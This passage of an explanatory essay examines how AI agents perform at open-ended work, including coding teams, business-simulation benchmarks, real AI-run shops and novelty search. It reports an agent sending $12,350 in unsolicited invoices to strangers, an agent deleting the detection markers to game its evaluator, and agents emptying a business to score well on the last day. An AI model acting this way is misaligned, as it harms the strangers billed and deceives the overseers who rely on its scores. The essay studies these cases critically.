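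Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that conflict, so their figures don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary work. But they report that Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, found interference in most of their tasks when two agents worked on the web framework Django without seeing each other's changes. In *CooperBench*, a benchmark of paired coding tasks, success was 30% lower on average when agents worked together than when they worked alone. Newer models may do better, but greater skill won't let an agent allow for a request it hasn't seen.

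### Constraints, whole-system tests and coordinators

The simplest remedy is a shared constraint, a rule that every service must follow, whatever its task. "No page shows an order without a password" would have stopped the link. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend rules where performance is hard to measure, because forbidding a competing activity can direct effort the way a reward would. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), agents that wrote parts of one program succeeded in 58.2% of cases with a full shared specification, and in 24.6% when most of its detail was removed. Even with the full specification, they did much worse than a single agent.

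A constraint covers only the interactions that someone foresaw. It can also fail when every service obeys it, as with the 90-second limits in the ambulance example. If ten services are each allowed to slow a page by 200 milliseconds, together they can slow it by two seconds.

Tests of the whole product can catch interactions that nobody foresaw. Like SlopCodeBench, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) requires the final program to meet every request made so far, but it also requires the program to still do everything it did before the work began. For the shop, this means someone must add a test for the new link, and the security tests must be repeated after the services' work is combined. However, a whole-system test happens only after both services have spent their budgets, and it can't show which one should give way.

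That takes a coordinator with authority over priorities, who could hold back the link until the security service has reviewed it. In a report on teams of coding agents, CooperBench (2026) attributes the difference between teams with a lead agent and pairs without one to a single step, in which the lead combines the agents' code into one version. Without a lead, when the agents' work conflicted, only the first agent's counted. The lead also spent turns reminding the other agent to mark items as done, but dropping this routine hardly affected accuracy, so the useful part of the job was the authority to combine the work.

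Coordinators can become a bottleneck, and Mediratta and colleagues doubt that one could keep up with requests from thousands of developers. They also found that when each agent knew the other's request, most pairs on clashing tasks agreed between themselves which one would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, though the pairs that agreed may have had easier tasks.

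The owner can keep an AI coordinator bounded, like a planner, by giving it a definite product and a deadline. But a coordinator can have a problem similar to the contractor's. If the owner judges it by sales, it has an incentive to take effort from security before every deadline. The owner can prevent this by reserving some effort for security that the coordinator can't reassign, and the size of the reserve doesn't have to be exact. In the example with 100 units, giving every unit to the first task would achieve a total of 80. Reserving 20 units for the second task, well short of the ideal 36, would raise the total to about 98.

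## How do AI systems do when the job has no end?

Running a company has no natural end, so researchers who let AI agents run businesses choose a last day in advance and score each agent mainly on the money it has that day. This gives the task a definite end and a result anyone can check, but it also determines what counts as good management.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It has a year to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and restock. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent is told that only its bank balance after one year counts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy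 could make about $63,000, roughly four times the leading score.

The score doesn't count the value of the final state, so an agent scores highest if it stops restocking before the last day and lets the machine run empty. In other simulations, some agents have ended with a lot of money and almost no other assets.

### A full bank account and no customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. The agents set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large clients. They had to infer how satisfied customers were from cancellations and complaints.

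Only three of the 16 models ended above the starting $1 million, and each did so only in the best of its three runs. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs.

A program that used no language model made $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted capacity to recent use. The comparison gives the program an advantage, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best one. Still, it shows that a few simple rules could beat every agent once someone had found the right ones for this market.

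GPT-5.6 Sol's company had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8's had lost all of its customers around the middle of its run. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week. GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance was only 10% below Claude Fable 5's, but a buyer would presumably pay much more for the company that still had customers.

A final balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. In E-Commerce Bench, a year-long test of online shops, GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, the most of 18 models. But it came 16th when Fan and colleagues ranked the models on avoiding fraud. About 18% of what it spent on orders went to fraudulent suppliers, compared with 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7, whose final balance ranked in the middle. Fraud did limited damage in this simulation because most of the dishonest suppliers' goods still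 arrived or their prices stayed within the normal range. A shop that ordered this carelessly could be ruined if its suppliers took the money and sent nothing.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three leading models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) describes the conditions in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026.

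In the table, spending is the sum of revenue and losses, and leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, though an agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten it. Astra spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and turned customers away because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly.

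A short window favours inaction because costs come first. Suppose a business costs F to start and then makes m a day. After T days, its profit is

mT − F

which is above zero only if T is greater than F/m. If F is $200 and m is $10, the business breaks even after 20 days. After 77 hours it is still about $168 down, and ranks below a business that never opened. Judged over a year, the first business would win easily.

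Even with more time, these 15 businesses might not have recovered. If an agent pays more for each customer than the customer brings in, m is negative and a longer window increases the loss. Claude Fable 5.2 earned 41 cents for every dollar it spent. All its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly less than its spending. Weak selling could therefore account for most of its loss, although a new shop with no reviews might also sell less than a typical one.

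The ranking is also fragile. One business that printed funeral programmes accounted for about half of Claude Fable 5.2's total loss. Without it, the average would have been $128.

An earlier experiment shows how much the ban on unsolicited messages may have mattered. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and had no revenue from customers. When Qwen 3.8 reached the limit on its email account, it used the payment company Stripe to send 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, to strangers who hadn't ordered the work. The experimenters cancelled the invoices. If two recipients had paid an average invoice, Qwen would have finished with more than its starting $300, which none of the seven did. Anyone judging the agents by their final balances would have counted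 those payments as business success.

The agents also spent long periods asleep, one of them for over 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 to run the models, nearly eight times the roughly $360 the agents spent on their businesses. A balance that leaves out the cost of running the models can therefore make a failure look much less expensive than it was.

### Businesses that stay open for months

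Andon Labs has also let AI agents manage businesses with no planned end date. In San Francisco, the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told the agent to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had made sales but no profit by August 2026. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a reporter's visit, saying the shop had "no customers" and was "losing money fast".

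Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff but lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. A 77-hour test could not have revealed this failure, because the policy was months old by the time Luna needed to apply it.

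A short evaluation period can also make an agent look more successful than it would over a longer one. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favourably on an agent running a café in Stockholm, only two weeks after Andon Labs handed it over. Curious visitors can fill a new café for that long, so it is too early to tell whether ordinary customers will cover the rent.

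The best reports on AI systems doing open-ended jobs concern vending machines. Anthropic called a small vending business in its office a good first test, partly because it is fairly straightforward. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee.

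These machines did not all do well at first. According to Slashdot, one went bankrupt after journalists talked its agent into giving away all its stock. But Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a little boring, and that after a year he doubted people could do much better. His company operates the machine, and by doing well he may not mean that it made a profit after all costs. If he is right, an AI agent can keep at least a simple business going for a year. The office machine had regular customers nearby who could ask for what they wanted, whereas the MMM-Bench businesses had to buy advertisements to find any customers.

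### Faster progress on jobs that end

AI systems have improved quickly at paid work with a clear end. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the same model lost an average of $203 per business in MMM-Bench.

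METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 report on AI capabilities relevant to AI research gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

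A freelance project is shorter than running a business, and it starts with a client who has already decided that the work is worth paying for and has written a description of it. An agent running a business has to find out what people will pay for, and may do excellent work on a product nobody wants.

Even business tasks with a definite end are far from solved. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 such tasks, built from a payments company's procedures. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal and follows the rules throughout. If an account must always hold at least $20, an agent that empties it has failed, even if a refund restores the money an hour later. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of attempts and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached the goal in 42.0% of attempts but succeeded in only 32.7%, because it sometimes broke the rules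 along the way. Final balances in the business simulations don't show this kind of failure.

### Why do the businesses do badly?

There are at least five possible explanations: weak memory, poor judgement, hard markets, start-up costs, and too short a window. Researchers can separate some of these in the simulations by changing one condition or putting a person in the agent's place.

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a startup for a simulated year, seeing only the last 20 turns and their own notes. How much a model used its notes was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and ended with the highest average, $1.27 million from a start of $200,000. This is a correlation, and a more capable model may do everything better, including taking notes.

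Giving models more memory did not reliably help. In an experiment by He and colleagues, three of four models did best when they could see their last 30 turns, and one did best with the original 20. All four did worse when they could see more turns than their best setting.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a correct formula for whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without checking any of them, and over the whole run it averaged about seven at once. The runtime showed the model its notes on every turn, so forgetting can't explain this failure. Luna's case looks more like a failure of memory, although the policy was still in storage and Luna only had to look for it.

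In other cases, it is unclear whether an agent's memory or its judgement is at fault. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases by agents of the same item from the same honest supplier. An agent that learned from experience should have pushed the price down over the year, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of doing so. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the team that built the test. The runtime deleted old text as the record grew, the agents rarely used the notes that survived, and the models received no training during the year. Any of these could explain the result, and the data do not show which one does.

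*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the market isn't to blame for the models' poor results. Eight models each ran a simulated online shop for 365 days in two agent frameworks, and three people who had never run an online shop were given the same task. The people ended with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination of model and framework averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% as much, and only 10 of the 16 combinations beat a simple program. Three people are a small sample, but they had the same customers, starting cash and number of days as the models, so none of those can explain the gap.

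The shop was difficult because orders come in at once, but a refund or bad review may come much later, and the agent has to connect it with a product it chose weeks before. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products on sale after refunds. The people removed a faulty product and then looked for a similar one, to keep the customers who wanted it.

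Unlike many of the agents, the people also kept working all year. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining work periods. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the last day of the year as day 285 and stopped adding products with 83 days to go. The first failure looks like poor judgement and the second like poor memory, but either would leave the owner with a shop that nobody was running.

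The market still affects how well AI systems do. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from their simulation, the job became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contrast between office vending machines and new online businesses suggests the same, although the two also differ in how long they ran and in the help people gave.

Start-up costs and short windows are the hardest explanations to separate, because a longer window helps mainly by giving a business time to recover its start-up costs. Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. But the result supports this only if a good manager could have made a profit in 50 days, even though the business has to spend money on a product well before the product brings in income.

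A delay in income can also expose bad judgement. In E-Commerce Bench, money from sales takes at least nine days to reach the shop. In two runs, GPT-5.5 agents spent too much to last until any of this money arrived, and went bankrupt on day 17. By contrast, 14 of the 18 models survived the same delay in every run.

The real businesses lack the human comparison that worked in MerchantBench. No people started with the same $1,000 and followed the same rules, so nobody knows whether a profit in 77 hours was realistic. A better experiment would include such people and let every business run for a year. It would record balances after a week, a month and six months, and separate one-off costs from the cost of winning each customer. At the end, an independent buyer could bid for each business, so that an agent would gain nothing by driving away customers or emptying its shelves before the last day.

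## Do ambitious discoveries need a stated goal?

A shop's bank balance can mislead its owner, but a better-run shop usually ends up with more money. Research may have no such figure, because the work that leads to a discovery often doesn't look like progress towards it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that for some ambitious aims, rewarding progress towards the goal can even prevent a search from reaching it.

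Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley use "stepping stones" to mean the intermediate results that a search has to pass through, and they call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to find them in a reasonable time. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the score becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious.

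People can use a goal to test whether a search has succeeded or to measure whether it is getting closer. Lehman and Stanley object to the second use.

### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze experiments, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot.

1. The researcher chooses how to describe a behaviour. For the maze, it is the robot's position when its time runs out.
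2. The program tests a first population of simple networks and records their behaviours.
3. It gives each network a novelty score, ρ, which is the mean distance from its behaviour x to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ. It looks for these in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
4. It adds a behaviour to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. It breeds the highest scorers with small random changes, tests the offspring and returns to step 3.

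The score is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

With k = 3, a robot that ends 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, while one that reaches an empty corner, 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 25. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances instead, which widen this gap. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that squared distances aren't a metric in the mathematical sense. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

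The score doesn't depend on where the exit is, so the program also has to check whether each robot has reached it to determine when to stop. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as effectively a standard evolutionary algorithm with a different measure of fitness.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with the same settings under different scoring rules. In the harder of their two mazes, dead ends lead close to the exit, and the only way out first takes the robot farther from the exit.

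| Task | Rewarded for progress | Rewarded for novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | All solved, after 56,334 tests on average | All solved, after 18,274 tests on average | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 3 solved | 39 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 2 solved | 5 solved | Not tested |
| Walking on two legs for 15 seconds, 50 runs | 2.88 metres on average | 4.04 metres on average | Not tested |

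On the hard maze, rewarding nearness to the exit worked no better than scoring the robots at random, because the search kept returning to the dead ends. Rewarding distance also worked poorly when robots had to learn to walk. Untrained robots fall over, so a score for distance favours the ones that fall farthest. More than 40% of the runs with this score ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Under novelty search, once the robots have fallen over in many different ways, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer. About 80% of these runs found a repeating gait, and the best robot walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best one rewarded for distance.

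The researchers chose mazes in which straight-line distance to the exit was a misleading measure of progress. With a map, they could have scored each robot by its remaining distance along the corridors, and that score would have improved all the way to the exit. But calculating that score requires knowing the route, which the search was supposed to find. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) tries to match novelty search on the same mazes by redesigning the environment and the objective, without defining novelty. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

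### Breeding a picture of a skull

In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe a website where people evolved images together. A small network generated each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. A user picked appealing images from a set of 15, the site bred new ones from them, and the user picked again. Users could publish a result for others to continue from. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images in seven years.

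One of the best-known images looks like a skull. Its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them weren't trying to make a skull.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set this skull and five other Picbreeder images as targets. They used the same software but replaced the users with a program that bred whichever images most resembled the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

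| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that recreated it | Average generations when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A failed run tested about 4.5 million images, at 150 per generation, while the skull's line of descent took about 1,100 images. Even the successful runs produced more complex networks than the originals. Networks that recreated the crescent had 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, because the search had assembled the image piece by piece.

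Woolley and Stanley tested whether the program failed because it compared images badly. They gave it the right network structure for the simple pattern, so that it only had to adjust five weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate comparison would make matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would be rejected sooner.

This is a good argument against using resemblance as a guide, but the experiment doesn't show that people can reach a chosen target by ignoring it. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The 1,100 images also leave out what other users were breeding at the time, most of which led nowhere near a skull. Picbreeder succeeded at a different task, producing images that somebody found interesting. A client who ordered a skull would probably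 not have got one, but a client who wanted any striking picture would have had thousands to choose from. The second request has no written criterion, so a person has to judge each image.

### How the goal gets back in

Novelty search needs a measure of difference, and whoever chooses it has some idea of what matters. Describing a maze robot by its final position is a natural choice if the aim is to reach a place. Lehman and Stanley accept that the choice biases the search, and they tested how much it matters on the hard maze:

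- When they described robots only by their distance from the exit, 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots in quite different places now counted as the same.
- When they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the final square, the search took about three times as long but still worked.
- When they recorded 200 positions along each robot's route, performance hardly changed.

So a crude measure can work if it keeps the right differences. Finding those differences is much harder outside a maze. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), the most challenging part of the method is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them. For instance, it isn't clear what number should express how different two chemistry experiments are.

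Novelty can also be too easy to find. When two outer walls of the maze were removed, a robot could always end up somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and it learned nothing about the maze. Rewarding nearness did no better there, so this result doesn't favour a stated goal, but it does limit the case for novelty. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) notes that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. Research fields are rarely restricted enough to avoid this problem. For example, a laboratory can always mix a compound that nobody has mixed before, but most such compounds are useless.

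Novelty search also doesn't refine what it finds, since a slightly better version of a known behaviour is hardly new. In *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020), an algorithm that scored novelty as well as the objective found better treatments faster at first, but within ten steps of evolution a simple algorithm that scored only the objective had overtaken it.

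Quality-diversity methods try to get the benefits of both. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The researcher chooses a performance score and a few features, then divides the features' possible values into a grid. For walking robots, the score might be speed, and the features might be the height of the body and the share of time each foot touches the ground. The program repeatedly picks a robot from the grid at random, makes an altered copy, tests it, and finds the cell that matches the copy's features. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

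A slow hopper therefore survives as long as it is the fastest hopper of its kind, and its descendants may be fast runners. The finished grid is useful in itself, because a robot with a damaged leg can try other gaits from it. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes other combinations, such as adding novelty and performance together, or searching for novelty first and performance afterwards. All of these methods need a score, so they do have an objective, but they don't compare every candidate with a single distant goal.

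The historical evidence for unplanned discovery is weaker than the experimental evidence. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman point out that engineers developed vacuum tubes long before anyone built a computer from them. The example is real, but people chose it because they already knew the outcome. Nobody has a list of the components from that time that led to nothing. Papers that other scientists recognize only decades later raise the same problem. The maze experiments avoid it because Lehman and Stanley counted every run, including the failures.

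### A goal stated in 1991 and reached in 2026

Some very ambitious goals have been public for decades before anyone reached them. One was to prove the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can focus. Waves can combine into an extremely sharp peak, but according to the conjecture the peak lasts only briefly, so focusing at a typical moment is far milder than in the worst case. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese-language news article *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. An OpenAI model proved it on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a version of the proof checked by Lean the next day.

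The proof covers every dimension and settles two other famous conjectures that follow from it. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about sets containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction. As Epoch AI's *New bounds for arithmetic Kakeya* explains, such a set can have zero volume, but under the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. People had previously proved the conjecture only in two and three dimensions.

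This rules out the strongest reading of Lehman and Stanley's claim, that stating an ambitious goal is an obstacle to reaching it, but it is compatible with their narrower claim about measuring progress. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without scoring how close a failed attempt came. According to 杨, the key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation, which does not appear in the conjecture.

Other steps did resemble the goal. In 2019, Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions, and in 2025 Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. Mathematicians can often solve a smaller version of a problem first. Picbreeder users have no comparable smaller version of a skull to aim at, so stepping stones may resemble the goal more often than the experiments with images suggest.

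Successes with stated goals are also easy to choose after the fact. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems that summer, at less than $2,000 each, without saying how many others it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If one attempt in ten had worked, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failures. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published on 6 October for its next big release, says that the accompanying files include figures on how many problems the model attempted. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

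### Who chose the problem?

Sogge arrived at local smoothing while working on a different subject, averages of functions over circles and other curves, in which Jean Bourgain had recently proved a major theorem. In his 1991 paper, Sogge proved that waves become somewhat smoother if one averages over a short stretch of time as well as over space, and he conjectured how large the gain could be. Part of the conjecture's importance became clear only later, because one step in the argument from local smoothing to the Kakeya conjecture comes from a 1999 paper by Terence Tao. The Kakeya conjecture itself grew out of a 1917 puzzle about turning a needle round in as little space as possible.

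In 1991, Sogge could not have used any criterion to tell that he had found a good problem. But good problems can also come from pursuing a goal. Nets Katz and Tao were looking for an intermediate step toward their goal when they framed a related statement, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, to be strong enough to imply a form of the original while using only the arithmetic of sums.

A question can also be valuable when the expected answer is wrong. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on the time a computer needs to solve certain logical puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane had proposed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had relied on it. Computer scientists now have to work out which of the tasks they thought were slow can be done faster.

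Earlier in 2026, OpenAI resolved a well-known question about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. It found the proof by running a general-purpose model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. So in all these cases, people had chosen the problems long before a model attempted them.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose unsolved problems for the benchmark, and an editorial board decides whether each is at least "moderately interesting". A computer must be able to verify any solution, so success is exactly defined once the board has used its judgement to choose a problem. Requiring computer verification also excludes questions that may matter more, such as which definition a new theory should start from. In a March conversation summarized by OpenAI (2026), Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that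 frontier research still depended on human judgement and careful goal-setting. Models have since become much better at proofs, but that is only indirect evidence about how well they would choose what to prove.

### AI systems that search openly

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and a database inspired partly by MAP-Elites keeps good and varied programs for the models to change further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method had needed since 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

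The search has no fixed route, but it has a definite score, such as the number of multiplications. Someone has to write the evaluator, and DeepMind's researchers name this requirement as the system's main limitation. The method also has no built-in last generation, so a run ends when it has used its computing budget or when its users decide that further improvement isn't worth pursuing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in the same year, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It changes the program around its language model, such as the tools for editing files, while the model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyses its own failures and produces a modified version of itself. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code,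 even when it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on tasks from SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Some of its ancestors had scored worse than the agents they came from, which fits Lehman and Stanley's account of stepping stones. The gains were much smaller when each version could build only on the latest one. The evaluator was a coding benchmark, with the usual faults of such benchmarks, and the run ended after a number of rounds that the researchers had set in advance.

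Agents can also exploit the evaluator. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims. An open search is good at finding such loopholes because it tries many strange variations. Its evaluator should therefore be kept where the agents can't edit it.

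Picbreeder now has an automated version, with Google's Gemini 2.5 in place of the users. The model looks at a grid of images and chooses which to breed. After 20 generations, it publishes one image to a shared archive and the session ends. The model's taste serves as the evaluator, although there is no target image or formula for quality. Finding out whether people share that taste would require asking them.

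### What an open search can promise

Novelty search would never end by itself. Lehman and Stanley point out that in the maze it could continue long after a robot had found the exit, sending robots to slightly different spots that were new but uninteresting. The owner of an open search can still limit three parts of the work.

The budget is the easiest part to specify. It can be a number of generations or a sum of money for each problem, and the usual stopping rules apply if there is some score to use. The size of the archive can also be limited. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the 250 most recent entries, all 40 runs still solved the hard maze. But a maze is small, and a research field may need older stepping stones for much longer.

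The search has to deliver the batch at the end. A service that looks for battery materials could deliver the 50 most promising candidates that differ from one another by some agreed measure, along with the test results and a count of everything it tried. Without that count, the recipients can't tell whether the method was productive or just lucky. The service should also keep its records of the candidates that didn't make the list, since nobody can yet know which of them are stepping stones to later discoveries.

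The review can have named judges and a closing date, but deciding which results matter, and understanding them well enough to build on them, takes much longer than checking whether the proofs are correct. Machines are quickly taking over the checking. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October came with formal proofs, and that Anthropic has cut the time it needs to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days to 30 hours. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 188 papers from that release in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related areas alone. An expert who spent a week on each would need more than three and a half years.

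OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts in its later release as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups of researchers to understand them. Such a group can agree to report on its progress by a set date and recommend which results deserve more work. Some funders similarly support a scientist for a fixed term and then review the results.

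With these limits, each round of the search is a bounded task. The battery service can deliver 50 properly tested candidates every month, on time and within budget, without ever finding a better battery.
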